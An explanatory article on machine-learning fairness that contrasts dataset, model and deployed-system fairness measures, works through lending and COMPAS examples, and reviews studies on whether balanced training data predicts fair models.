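# Why a fair dataset does not ensure a fair AI system, and how to evaluate fairness across the pipeline

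## What does fairness mean for a dataset, a model and a deployed system?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how software that learns from data treats different groups of people, and how to measure and reduce differences in that treatment. Banks use such software to decide who gets a mortgage, employers use it to sort job applications, and some US courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Interest in the subject rose sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that among defendants who received a high-risk score, about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended.

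Fairness is hard to evaluate partly because an AI system comes out of a pipeline with many stages, from choosing the task and collecting data to training, deployment and monitoring. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual order. Developers select a population, then choose the features to record about each person, such as income or past convictions, and the label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. They clean the data and set part of it aside for testing. They train several models on the rest, keep the best one, check it on the test data, and turn its raw output into something usable, for instance by choosing the score above which an applicant gets a loan. Then they deploy it on people who may differ from the people in the data, a difference known as distribution shift.

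In practice, according to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), fairness work often means only enforcing one arbitrarily chosen metric at one point in this sequence. The paper proposes examining the design choices at every stage to look for the root cause of unfairness.

At any stage, a fairness comparison needs groups, which are defined by a protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race or age. *Fairness*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, lists the traits that US federal law protects, including race, religion, national origin, sex, age (40 and over), pregnancy, disability and veteran status. Which traits matter depends on the application. A US lender may not use an applicant's sex when deciding on a mortgage, but a doctor diagnosing breast cancer has good reason to consider a patient's sex.

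Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not necessarily stop a model from inferring it. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that many features correlate slightly with the attribute and that a model can combine them. For example, a model can make a good guess at someone's sex from a whole browsing history, even though a visit to one website reveals almost nothing. A fairness analysis therefore still needs to consider the groups when the model does not use the attribute as an input.

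Fairness can be measured in the dataset, the model or the deployed system. A dataset fairness measure is computed from the data alone, a model fairness measure from a trained model's predictions on test data, and a system fairness measure from the decisions or outcomes of the system in use. These measures describe different things. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) studied software that detects emotions in photographs of faces. For the datasets, they examined whether the demographics were balanced and how strongly emotion was associated with demographics. For the models, they examined whether accuracy was equal across groups and how the errors differed.

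### Measuring the data

The most familiar complaint about a dataset is that some group barely appears in it. This is a form of representational imbalance, which means that groups make up unequal shares of a dataset. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, is a standard example. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

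Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, borrow much of their toolkit for this from ecology, where researchers have long counted species. Take their example of a face dataset that is 45% white, 45% Black and 10% Indian. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest, is 4.5. Another measure, the effective number of species, is

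exp(−Σ p_g ln p_g),

where p_g is the share of group g. Here it comes to about 2.6, so the dataset is roughly as diverse as one with 2.6 groups of equal size. Neither calculation involves the labels, and both work on data that have none.

Equal shares can still hide a lopsided dataset. Label association is a statistical link between group and label; Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call it stereotypical bias. *Biased Heritage* (2025) gives the example of AffectNet, a dataset of facial expressions with more women among the happy faces and more men among the angry ones. A common measure of such a link is Cramér's V. One counts the people in each combination of group and label, works out how many there would be if group and label were unrelated, and adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count. That sum is the chi-squared statistic, χ². Then

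V = √[ (χ²/n) / min(number of groups − 1, number of labels − 1) ],

where n is the number of people. V runs from 0, for no link, to 1, for a complete one.

The two properties are separate, and people may mean either one when they call a dataset "balanced". Two invented datasets of 1,000 people each show the difference. The first has 500 people from each of two groups, with positive labels for 400 people in one group and 100 in the other, so its imbalance ratio is a perfect 1 but its V is 0.6. The second has 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, with positive labels for half of each group, so its imbalance ratio is 9 but its V is 0.

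When the label is yes-or-no, a simpler way to look for a link between group and label is to compare base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. The label recorded in a dataset may not be the true one, because it often stands in for something else. Suresh and Guttag give the example of "arrested" standing in for having committed a crime. If police arrest one group more readily, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups commit crimes at the same rate.

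### Measuring the model

Once there is a model, there are predictions. Write G for a person's group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the model's prediction, with 1 as the positive value. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal rates of positive predictions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

In a loan example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a model predicts the positive class for 36 of 60 people in one group (60%) and 12 of 40 in the other (30%). The model therefore fails a fairness test that requires equal rates of positive predictions. The test does not measure whether the predictions were correct.

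Demographic parity is most appealing where groups have an equal claim to some good. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticize it more strongly, for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by approving both groups at the same rate, even if it chose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other. And if base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, because that predictor's approval rate for each group would equal the group's base rate.

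Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares groups only among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

For y = 1, this requires the same true positive rate across groups, meaning the share of truly positive people whom the model marks positive. For y = 0, it requires the same false positive rate, the share of truly negative people whom the model marks positive. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies both versions.

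The main objection to equalized odds, which *Classification* sets out, is that when base rates differ between groups, the most accurate available predictor will generally have different error rates, so forcing them to be equal can mean serving some group worse than necessary. The reply is that mistakes harm people, and that it matters if the same disadvantaged group keeps being harmed. Another concern is that the criterion takes Y as the standard of merit. If Y reflects past injustice, equal error rates with respect to Y are weak evidence of fairness.

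### A formula that carries over and one that cannot

The statistical parity difference is the gap that demographic parity sets to zero. For a model it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A).

Replace Ŷ with Y and the same expression becomes a dataset measure, the gap between the base rates:

P(Y = 1 | G = B) − P(Y = 1 | G = A).

In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) compared the data and model versions of group measures. They used the only two measures for which they had both versions, this difference and the corresponding ratio, which they call disparate impact. Cramér's V also works with predictions in place of labels, as does mutual information, another measure of association, which appears in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019). All these measures need one column of yes-or-no values and a column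 of groups, and the calculation is the same whether the values are labels from the dataset or predictions from a model.

Equalized odds compares predictions (Ŷ) with labels (Y), so it has no meaningful counterpart for labels alone. Substituting Y for Ŷ would give every group a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so every dataset would pass.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM that makes this distinction in its code. The dataset measures take a single dataset as input, while the model measures take two, one with the true labels and one with the predicted labels. The toolkit includes the statistical parity difference for both datasets and models, but differences in error rates only for models.

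### Two groups of 500 people

An invented example makes the consequence concrete. A dataset holds 500 people from group A and 500 from group B, and in each group 250 people would repay a loan. Every dataset measure described so far comes out perfect: the imbalance ratio is 1, Cramér's V is 0, and the gap between the base rates is 0. A model trained on such data has a true positive rate of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both. On test data with the same make-up, it produces these results:

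| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 225 | 150 |
| Would repay, refused | 25 | 100 |
| Would not repay, approved | 25 | 25 |
| Would not repay, refused | 225 | 225 |
| Approved in total | 250 (50%) | 175 (35%) |

The statistical parity difference is zero in the labels but −0.15 in the predictions. Four times as many creditworthy people in B as in A are denied loans. B's approval rate is 70% of A's, which would fail the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Researchers use the term "bias amplification" for the general pattern in which group is more strongly linked to predictions than to labels.

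A model can behave like this simply because the recorded features predict repayment less well for B. Shome and colleagues write that a model cannot be biased towards a group if its training data is unbiased. If "unbiased" means scoring zero on the measures they use, this example is a counterexample to their claim.

It also helps to see how the approval rate comes about. For any group with base rate p,

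approval rate = (true positive rate × p) + (false positive rate × (1 − p)).

The approval rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 for B. If the model's false positive rate for B rises from 0.1 to 0.4, B's approval rate becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, the same as A's. The statistical parity difference is then zero in both the data and the model, but the model has become worse for B. It still refuses 100 people in B who would repay, and it now lends to 100 who would not, compared with 25 in A. Hardt and colleagues had this kind of careless lender in mind. Agreement between a dataset measure and a model measure is therefore weak evidence about errors, even when both use the same formula.

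### Measuring the system in use

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that an algorithm's output is often one input to a larger decision process, as when a judge reads a risk score or a doctor reads a test result. Suppose that loan officers review the approvals of the original model, which approves 50% of applicants from A and 35% from B. They uphold every approval from A but overturn one in five from B. B's approval rate falls from 35% to 28%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 22, even though the model has not changed.

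What the decision does to people matters as well. Chouldechova works through a simple sentencing policy in which defendants with a low-risk score get the minimum penalty and defendants with a high-risk score get the maximum. Take people from two groups who did not reoffend. The difference in their average penalty is then

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

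The same gap in error rates does twice as much harm if the range of penalties doubles. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. A high score may then bring a benefit, so the same gap could favour the group that it harms when scores are used in sentencing. An evaluator could not tell these cases apart from measurements of the model alone.

*ECHO* (2025) describes deployment bias, in which people use a model in a setting it was not designed for, often by letting a tool meant to assist them act on its own. In chatbots and other language products, the deployed system includes instructions, filters and refusal rules as well as the model, so testing the model alone may give a different result from testing the whole product.

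Some measures are also much easier to calculate after deployment than others. Approval rates require only the decisions and each person's group, and the Carnegie Mellon chapter recommends monitoring them routinely. Error rates require knowing which decisions were right, and false negatives are especially hard to count. A bank can see which borrowers defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. So a developer who checked equalized odds on test data may be able to check only demographic parity after launch.

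### Where developers can intervene

Bellamy and colleagues classify methods for reducing a fairness gap by what they change. Pre-processing changes the training data. Joint balancing, for example, resamples or reweights the data so that label and group become independent. In-processing changes the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty for unfair predictions to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs but not the model itself, for example by setting a lower approval cut-off for one group. In the two-group example, label and group are already independent, so joint balancing would leave every person's weight unchanged.

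### When the definitions conflict

Any of these fixes needs a fairness target, and the common targets are hard to combine. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a software package for the statistical language R, sorts model measures into three families: independence, which includes demographic parity; separation, which includes equalized odds; and sufficiency, which includes predictive parity. Predictive parity means that a positive prediction is right equally often in each group. The company behind COMPAS pointed to this property.

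The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds follows from the formula for the approval rate. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Subtract one group's approval rate from the other's and what remains is

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves good and bad applicants at the same rate, which would make the model useless. When the base rates differ, a useful model can satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, but not both.

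Chouldechova found a similar relation behind the COMPAS dispute. Within any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate,

where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are right. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as far as the records show. Put those base rates into the formula and hold the PPV and the true positive rate equal across the two groups. The false positive rate for Black defendants then has to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. A tool with the property that the company defended could not also have had equal error rates, which is what ProPublica had found missing.

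Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores that express a probability. They required that a given score correspond to the same probability in every group, and that average scores be equal across groups, both among people who are truly positive and among people who are truly negative. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

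These conflicts make it easy to misread a difference between stages. For example, suppose the base rates in a dataset are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and a model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups. The model approves 58% of A and 42% of B, so the gap in positive rates falls from 20 points in the labels to 16 in the predictions. A team that measures the data by positive rates but the model by true positive rates would instead report a fall from 20 points to zero, and could wrongly conclude that training removed the bias. Training accounts for 4 of those 20 points, and the change of definition accounts for the other 16. The example with 500 people in each group avoids this problem because the base rates are equal and the same formula is used for labels and predictions, so its 15-point gap is a real difference between the data and the model.

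## How well do dataset scores predict a trained model's fairness?

A dataset's scores can differ from a model's scores, as the example of two groups of 500 borrowers showed, but the two might still agree in practice. If datasets with wide gaps between groups usually produced models with wide gaps, a developer could learn a good deal from a calculation that takes seconds, before training a model. Researchers who measured both have found correlations ranging from strongly positive to moderately negative, and much of the difference seems to come from how they varied the data.

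### 1,600 rounds of training and testing

Shome and colleagues used five datasets common in fairness research: German credit applicants, COMPAS defendants, a US survey of medical spending (MEPS), a bank's marketing calls, and census records used to predict income (Adult). They studied two protected attributes in three of the datasets and one in each of the other two, giving eight dataset-attribute pairs. They trained four kinds of model on each pair: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost. They repeated each of the 32 combinations 50 times, for 1,600 runs in all.

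In each round, the researchers randomly split the records into a training set (75%) and a test set (25%). They calculated the statistical parity difference and disparate impact on the training labels, trained the model, and calculated the same two measures on its predictions for the test set. They rescaled every score so that a higher number meant more bias, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between data scores and model scores across the rounds. The correlation is 1 if a higher data score always comes with a higher model score, −1 if it always comes with a lower one, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

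Full training sets drawn this way overlap heavily, so their scores are similar. To get more varied scores, the researchers also trained on random 60% samples of the training set, the smallest size that mostly preserved accuracy. In another experiment, they started with three features and added one at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation for each pair across the four algorithms and two measures.

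| Dataset and attribute | Records | 60% samples | Full training sets | Varying features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, age | 1,000 | 0.20 to 0.48 | −0.21 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| German, sex | 1,000 | 0.13 to 0.53 | −0.21 to 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.07 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,167 | 0.29 to 0.71 | −0.09 to 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| COMPAS, sex | 6,167 | 0.29 to 0.55 | 0.01 to 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| MEPS, race | 15,675 | −0.11 to 0.17 | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.20 to −0.08 |
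| Bank, age | 30,488 | −0.21 to 0.06 | −0.20 to −0.08 | −0.19 to −0.13 |
| Adult, race | 45,222 | −0.17 to 0.36 | −0.58 to −0.11 | −0.27 to −0.14 |
| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 0.00 to 0.16 | −0.37 to 0.02 | −0.27 to −0.05 |

Shome and colleagues report that data and model scores are positively correlated in the 60% samples, and so "convey the same information". That fits the two small datasets, German and COMPAS, much better than the three large ones. Of the 64 correlations, 30 are statistically significant at the 5% level. All 30 are positive, and 26 come from German and COMPAS. None of the 24 correlations for MEPS, Bank and Adult-sex is significant. Even at the highest correlation, 0.71 for logistic regression on COMPAS-race, the ranking by data score accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranking by model score.

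On full training sets, the relationship mostly disappears or reverses. Of the 64 correlations, 48 are negative, and the lowest is −0.58, for a decision tree on the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute. Only 13 correlations are significant, and nine of those are negative.

In the feature experiment, the data scores correlated only weakly with the model's fairness because both data measures use only the group and label columns. Adding a feature can change the model a great deal, but it cannot change those measures. The paper describes the correlations as not significant, but 41 of the 64 meet its own 5% threshold. Each correlation is based on several hundred rounds, so even a very weak one can be significant. None is larger than 0.30 in either direction, so a data score is still almost no help in choosing which features to include.

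### What a correlation across resamples can show

The paper interprets a negative correlation as a sign that the model is less biased than its training data. A correlation cannot show that, because it only measures whether two scores rise and fall together. Suppose three rounds have gaps of 10, 11 and 12 points in the labels and 22, 21 and 20 points in the predictions. The correlation is −1, yet the model's gap is around twice the data's in every round.

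Training sets drawn from the same pool also vary very little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. If 20% of a group of 10,000 people have a positive label, the base rate in random samples of 7,500 typically differs from 20% by about 0.2 percentage points. That difference is too small to matter to a lender or court, and randomness in training could easily hide its effect. Shome and colleagues found that model scores tended to vary more than data scores, partly because each model started from a different random state.

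The split between training and test data creates a further problem. If each group is split in the same proportions, then

0.75 × (base rate in training set) + 0.25 × (base rate in test set) = base rate in full dataset.

The right-hand side is constant, so when the gap between the groups is one point wider than usual in the training set, it must be three points narrower than usual in the test set. A model's predictions on the test set depend on the features of the people in it, so a test set with fewer creditworthy people from one group will usually get fewer approvals for that group. The gap in predictions therefore tends to follow the gap in the test set, which moves in the opposite direction to the gap in the training set. This lowers the correlation, whatever the model has learned.

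With 60% samples this push is much weaker. If two separate random samples contain shares a and b of a dataset, the correlation between their base rates is

−√[ ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)) ].

For a full training set and its test set (a = 0.75, b = 0.25), this correlation is −1. A 60% sample of the training set contains 45% of the full dataset, so the correlation is about −0.52. The base rates of these smaller samples also vary nearly twice as much as those of full training sets. So moving from 60% samples to full training sets would lower the correlation even if models behaved the same way with both.

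Another explanation, from Shome and colleagues, is that a model with enough data learns to get around some of the bias in it. That may be true, but their design cannot separate this from the effect of the split. The split cannot explain everything, since logistic regression on COMPAS still shows correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 on full training sets. A cleaner experiment would change the training data substantially and test every model on the same separate set of people.

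### The case for testing data early

Even so, testing data before training can be worthwhile without a high correlation, because the test takes very little computation. Shome and colleagues propose three uses for it. It could expose a faulty collection process early enough to fix it. It could save the cost and energy of training a model that would fail a fairness test. It could also run automatically on a system in use, to warn that the incoming data have drifted.

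The paper describes a common practice that complicates the third use. Developers build the next training set from cases a deployed model has processed, using the model's own predictions as labels. A gap in those labels is then a gap in the model's predictions. The warning may still be useful, but it now measures the model's fairness.

The two-group example shows that a good score on a data test cannot establish that a model is fair, which greatly limits the test's power. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that unbiased data cannot produce a biased model. The paper relies on that claim when it interprets negative correlations, to rule out the possibility that training made things worse.

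Experiments also support this. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated bias in a dataset from unfairness in how a model reaches its decisions. They measured the second by pairing each person with the most similar person in the other group and comparing how much weight the model gave to each feature for each of them. When the data were unbiased and the model treated the two people in each pair alike, its decisions also satisfied demographic parity. Biased data or unfair decision-making alone was enough to break demographic parity, and unfair decision-making had the stronger influence. When both were present, their effects could add up or cancel out.

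So a bad data score is a reason to investigate, but the model still needs testing even if the score is good. A rank correlation doesn't establish how bad a score must be to justify stopping a project, and Shome and colleagues say that the practical application of their correlation analysis remains unclear.

### Datasets skewed on purpose

*Biased Heritage* comes much closer to the cleaner experiment. It started with AffectNet, a facial expression dataset, and used the FairFace model to estimate each person's gender and race. It cut the data down until every group was equally represented within every emotion. It then built datasets with known skews from this balanced data, keeping the total size and the mix of emotions constant for each attribute.

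The researchers skewed the data in three ways. The first changed a group's share by the same amount in every emotion, which creates representational imbalance without label association. The second changed the group's share only among happy faces, and the third changed it in opposite directions among angry and sad faces. The share of women, or of white faces in the race datasets, took 11 values from none to all. Three kinds of skew, two attributes and 11 values make 66 datasets. The researchers repeated each one with three random seeds and trained a ResNet50 image model every time, which gave them 198 pairs of dataset and model. They tested all the models on AffectNet's own test set of 3,488 images, so changing the training data did not change the test data.

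Label association, measured by Cramér's V, was a good predictor. Averaged over gender and race, its rank correlation with each of the seven model measures was above 0.53, and the highest was 0.70, for demographic parity. The paper's version of demographic parity gives every true emotion equal weight, so a gap can only come from groups being misclassified differently, not from one group having more happy faces in the test set. This removes the usual conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, and may be one reason the seven measures agreed so well.

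Representational imbalance in a dataset can predict disparity in the trained model, but label association can hide the relationship. Across all the experiments, the correlations were slightly negative and weaker than 0.15. Two thirds of the datasets had skews aimed at particular emotions, and in those, label association drove the models' scores. Among the datasets where representation was the only skew, one correlation reached 0.83. That correlation was with overall disparity, which averages how far each group's true positive rate falls short of the best group's. The 0.83 depends partly on extreme datasets in which a group is missing or is the only one left. Without them, the correlations with overall disparity were still above 0.68, but those with the paper's four adapted measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, went as low as 0.34.

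Representational imbalance generally caused smaller changes than label association did. Its correlation of 0.83 means that the ordering was consistent, not that it is the bigger problem. The researchers conclude that someone building such a dataset should worry more about emotions linked to particular groups than about perfect demographic balance.

These results are better evidence than those from resampling, but they come from a very wide range of skews. In the original AffectNet, women make up 28% of angry faces and 60% of happy ones, while the experiment varied these shares from 0% to 100%. A measure that easily separates such extremes may not separate two ordinary datasets. The group labels are also estimates from FairFace, whose accuracy can be as low as about 75% for race and 92% for gender.

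Even here, the data score sometimes ranked datasets incorrectly. Cramér's V rated a skew in happy faces as worse than opposite skews in angry and sad faces, but the models trained on the angry-and-sad datasets were more biased on most measures.

### Same data score, different models

Datasets with nearly the same scores can produce models that differ in fairness. In *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) drew samples of different sizes from AffectNet while preserving its demographic make-up, so every sample had practically the same imbalance and label association. Yet overall disparity by race fell from 0.42 for models trained on 1% of the data to 0.27 for those trained on all of it.

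They also tried balancing the data, and compared the results with unbalanced samples of similar size:

| AffectNet training data | Images | Overall disparity for the balanced attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced by race | 32,452 | 0.297 (race) |
| Not balanced | 36,907 | 0.284 (race) |
| Balanced by gender | 117,790 | 0.091 (gender) |
| Not balanced | 102,204 | 0.157 (gender) |

Balancing by race removed a large imbalance, since 64% of the original faces were white, but had no measurable effect on the model's racial disparity. Balancing by gender hardly changed the overall shares, which were already close to equal, but it removed the association between men and anger and between women and happiness, and the model's gender disparity fell by about two fifths. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second dataset, FER+. This pattern fits the later finding that associations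 between groups and labels matter more than group shares. However, they also suggest that image quality might differ between racial groups, which equal numbers would not fix.

The choice of model also affects fairness, so a single dataset score cannot predict the results of every model trained on that data. Hosseini and colleagues gave four facial expression datasets overall bias scores between 27.9% and 30.4%. They then scored seven models, apparently all trained on the four datasets merged into one. The scores ranged from 14.6 for ResNet, a conventional image network, to 19.0 for ViT, which uses the newer transformer design. On one measure, the balance between missed and false detections across racial groups, the models ranged from 29 to 62.

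The data score averages seven measures of the data and the model score averages four measures of predictions, with no common unit, so the drop from about 30 to 15 does not show that training halved the bias. Something is also wrong with at least one of the seven measures in the data score. The paper reports normalised mutual information between gender and expression of 26% to 33%, but its formula gives only about 2% when applied to the paper's own counts for the four datasets combined.

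Hosseini and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between the dataset and model scores, but their tables allow a rough check. In all four datasets, age has a higher overall bias score than gender. Age also has a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence, a simpler measure of how much the mix of expressions differs between groups. It is 2.2% for age in every dataset and at most 1.1% for gender. But all seven models show more bias for gender than for age. Someone who used the dataset scores to decide which of these two attributes to examine first would have chosen the wrong one. Hosseini and colleagues warn that dataset measures and model measures cannot replace each other.

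### Prediction without a theory

All of these studies train many models and then look for patterns. Predicting how a given dataset will affect a model before training it would be a stronger achievement. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no theory can yet do this for fairness, and that developers who adjust their data are working by trial and error. They contrast this with scaling laws, which let a laboratory predict a model's average training error from its size and computing budget before the expensive run begins.

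Their example is an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics do. They ask what share of the training images for each profession should show women to achieve this. They write that using the target share does not work, and that no known training method produces the desired result. They want an explanation of why training produces a bias, not just a formula that fits past results, so that the prediction still holds for a new kind of model.

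Biderman and colleagues add that research on gender bias has yet to build on families of models released for studying training, such as Pythia, a set of language models with copies saved at many points in training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) is one exception. It tracked how Pythia models link occupations with gender and found that bias can appear suddenly, without a matching change in ordinary performance. Stopping one model's training early would have improved its fairness by 92.5% on the paper's measure and lowered its accuracy on a language test by 1.7%. No score computed from the dataset could have revealed this, because the stopping point is not a property of the data.

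The most encouraging evidence for prediction comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), which studied a much larger dataset, 400 million captioned images that developers have used to train image models. The researchers used software to find the people in the images and label their perceived gender, then counted how often each gender appeared with particular categories of people in the captions. A straight-line fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the data: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

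This approach uses the data in much more detail than a single score for a whole dataset. It predicts which categories a model will link with men or with women, and simple counting provides most of the predictive power. But Girrbach and colleagues fitted their line to models that already existed. To solve the image generator problem, a developer would need to know that the same line still holds after the training images change, and for a model not yet trained.

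## How can a balanced dataset produce an unfair model?

In the example of 500 borrowers from each group, the model served B worse than A even though the data were balanced. This can happen without any fault in training. Balancing changes how many people of each kind a dataset contains, but not what it records about them, and the recorded features may predict repayment less well for B. The features may also contain unlabelled information about group membership, or mix group and label in a way that reweighting cannot undo.

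### Features that predict less well for one group

Suppose the lender records one yes-or-no feature, X, such as whether an applicant draws a regular salary. X is 1 for 90% of the people in A who would repay, for 60% of the people in B who would repay, and for 10% of those who would not repay in either group. The counts are then:

| | A, X = 1 | A, X = 0 | B, X = 1 | B, X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
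| Would repay | 225 | 25 | 150 | 100 |
| Would not repay | 25 | 225 | 25 | 225 |
| Share who would repay | 90% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

There are only four fixed rules for using a yes-or-no feature X: approve everyone, approve no one, approve when X is 1, or approve when X is 0. These rules are right for 50%, 50%, 90% and 10% of applicants in A, and for 50%, 50%, 75% and 25% in B. Choosing among them at random averages their accuracies, so it can't beat the best one. Approving when X is 1 is therefore the most accurate rule for each group and for both together, whether or not the model uses the group as an input. It produces the same error rates as the original example: true positive rates of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both.

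More data would not remove this gap. A million applicants would make the estimates of the shares in the last row more precise, but the best rule would stay the same. Recruiting extra applicants from B would not help either, because the shares within B would not change. Reweighting changes the rule only when it is extreme. Once creditworthy people make up more than about 69% of B's weight in the training data, a model that uses group membership does best by approving everyone in B, including all 250 who would default.

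The lender could match A's error rates to B's by randomly refusing about a third of A's applicants with X = 1 and randomly approving about 4% of those with X = 0. This would lower accuracy for A from 90% to 75% without helping anyone in B. To help the 100 creditworthy people in B whom the model refuses, the lender needs to record something else that distinguishes them from the 225 who would default, such as tax returns for the self-employed.

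Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, generalize this reasoning by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, given the recorded features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from a difference between the model's usual prediction and the best one, where "usual" means the majority vote of models trained on different samples. Variance is the effect of individual models straying from that usual prediction. The gap between the groups is then

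gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts negatively wherever the usual prediction differs from the best one, since straying from it then helps.

A more flexible model can reduce bias, more data can reduce variance, and only new features can reduce noise. In the lending example, the error rates are 10% and 25%, and the whole 15-point gap comes from noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero without more information or added bias or variance. The random refusals in A are an example of adding bias or variance to reduce the gap.

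Chen and colleagues used ordinary, unbalanced data, but their experiments show how to separate the parts of an error gap between groups. They trained random forests on growing samples of the Adult income data, without sex as a feature. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%, which means that variance caused much of the gap in small samples. The fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain less of women's pay than men's in these jobs, and that finer job categories could help.

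In a second experiment, the researchers predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite having nearly the same death rate, around 10–11%. Neither group size nor death rate explains this pattern. In predictions of book ratings, however, the researchers estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

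A more recent intensive-care study supports the warning about group shares. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added data from other sources and found no statistically significant relationship, for any subgroup, between the change in the subgroup's share of the data and the change in the model's performance for that subgroup. The paper called naive balancing "an uninformative data selection heuristic".

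### Patterns that nobody labelled

Images contain far more than their labels record. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing the labels would prevent bias amplification. They used COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and imSitu, whose labels describe actions such as cooking. They removed images until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women.

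To measure the link with gender, they trained a second model, an "attacker", to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from its labels alone. They trained another attacker to guess gender from the first model's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. To account for the first model's mistakes, they also flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model. Amplification is the attacker's accuracy with the model's outputs minus its accuracy with these degraded labels.

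| Dataset | Gender guessed from true labels | From degraded labels | From model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing nearly removed the link between gender and the labels, but it did not reduce amplification. It did make the model's outputs less revealing of gender, by 7 points in COCO and 2 in imSitu. The measure may also exaggerate amplification, because one attacker had the model's detailed numerical scores and the other had only yes-or-no labels.

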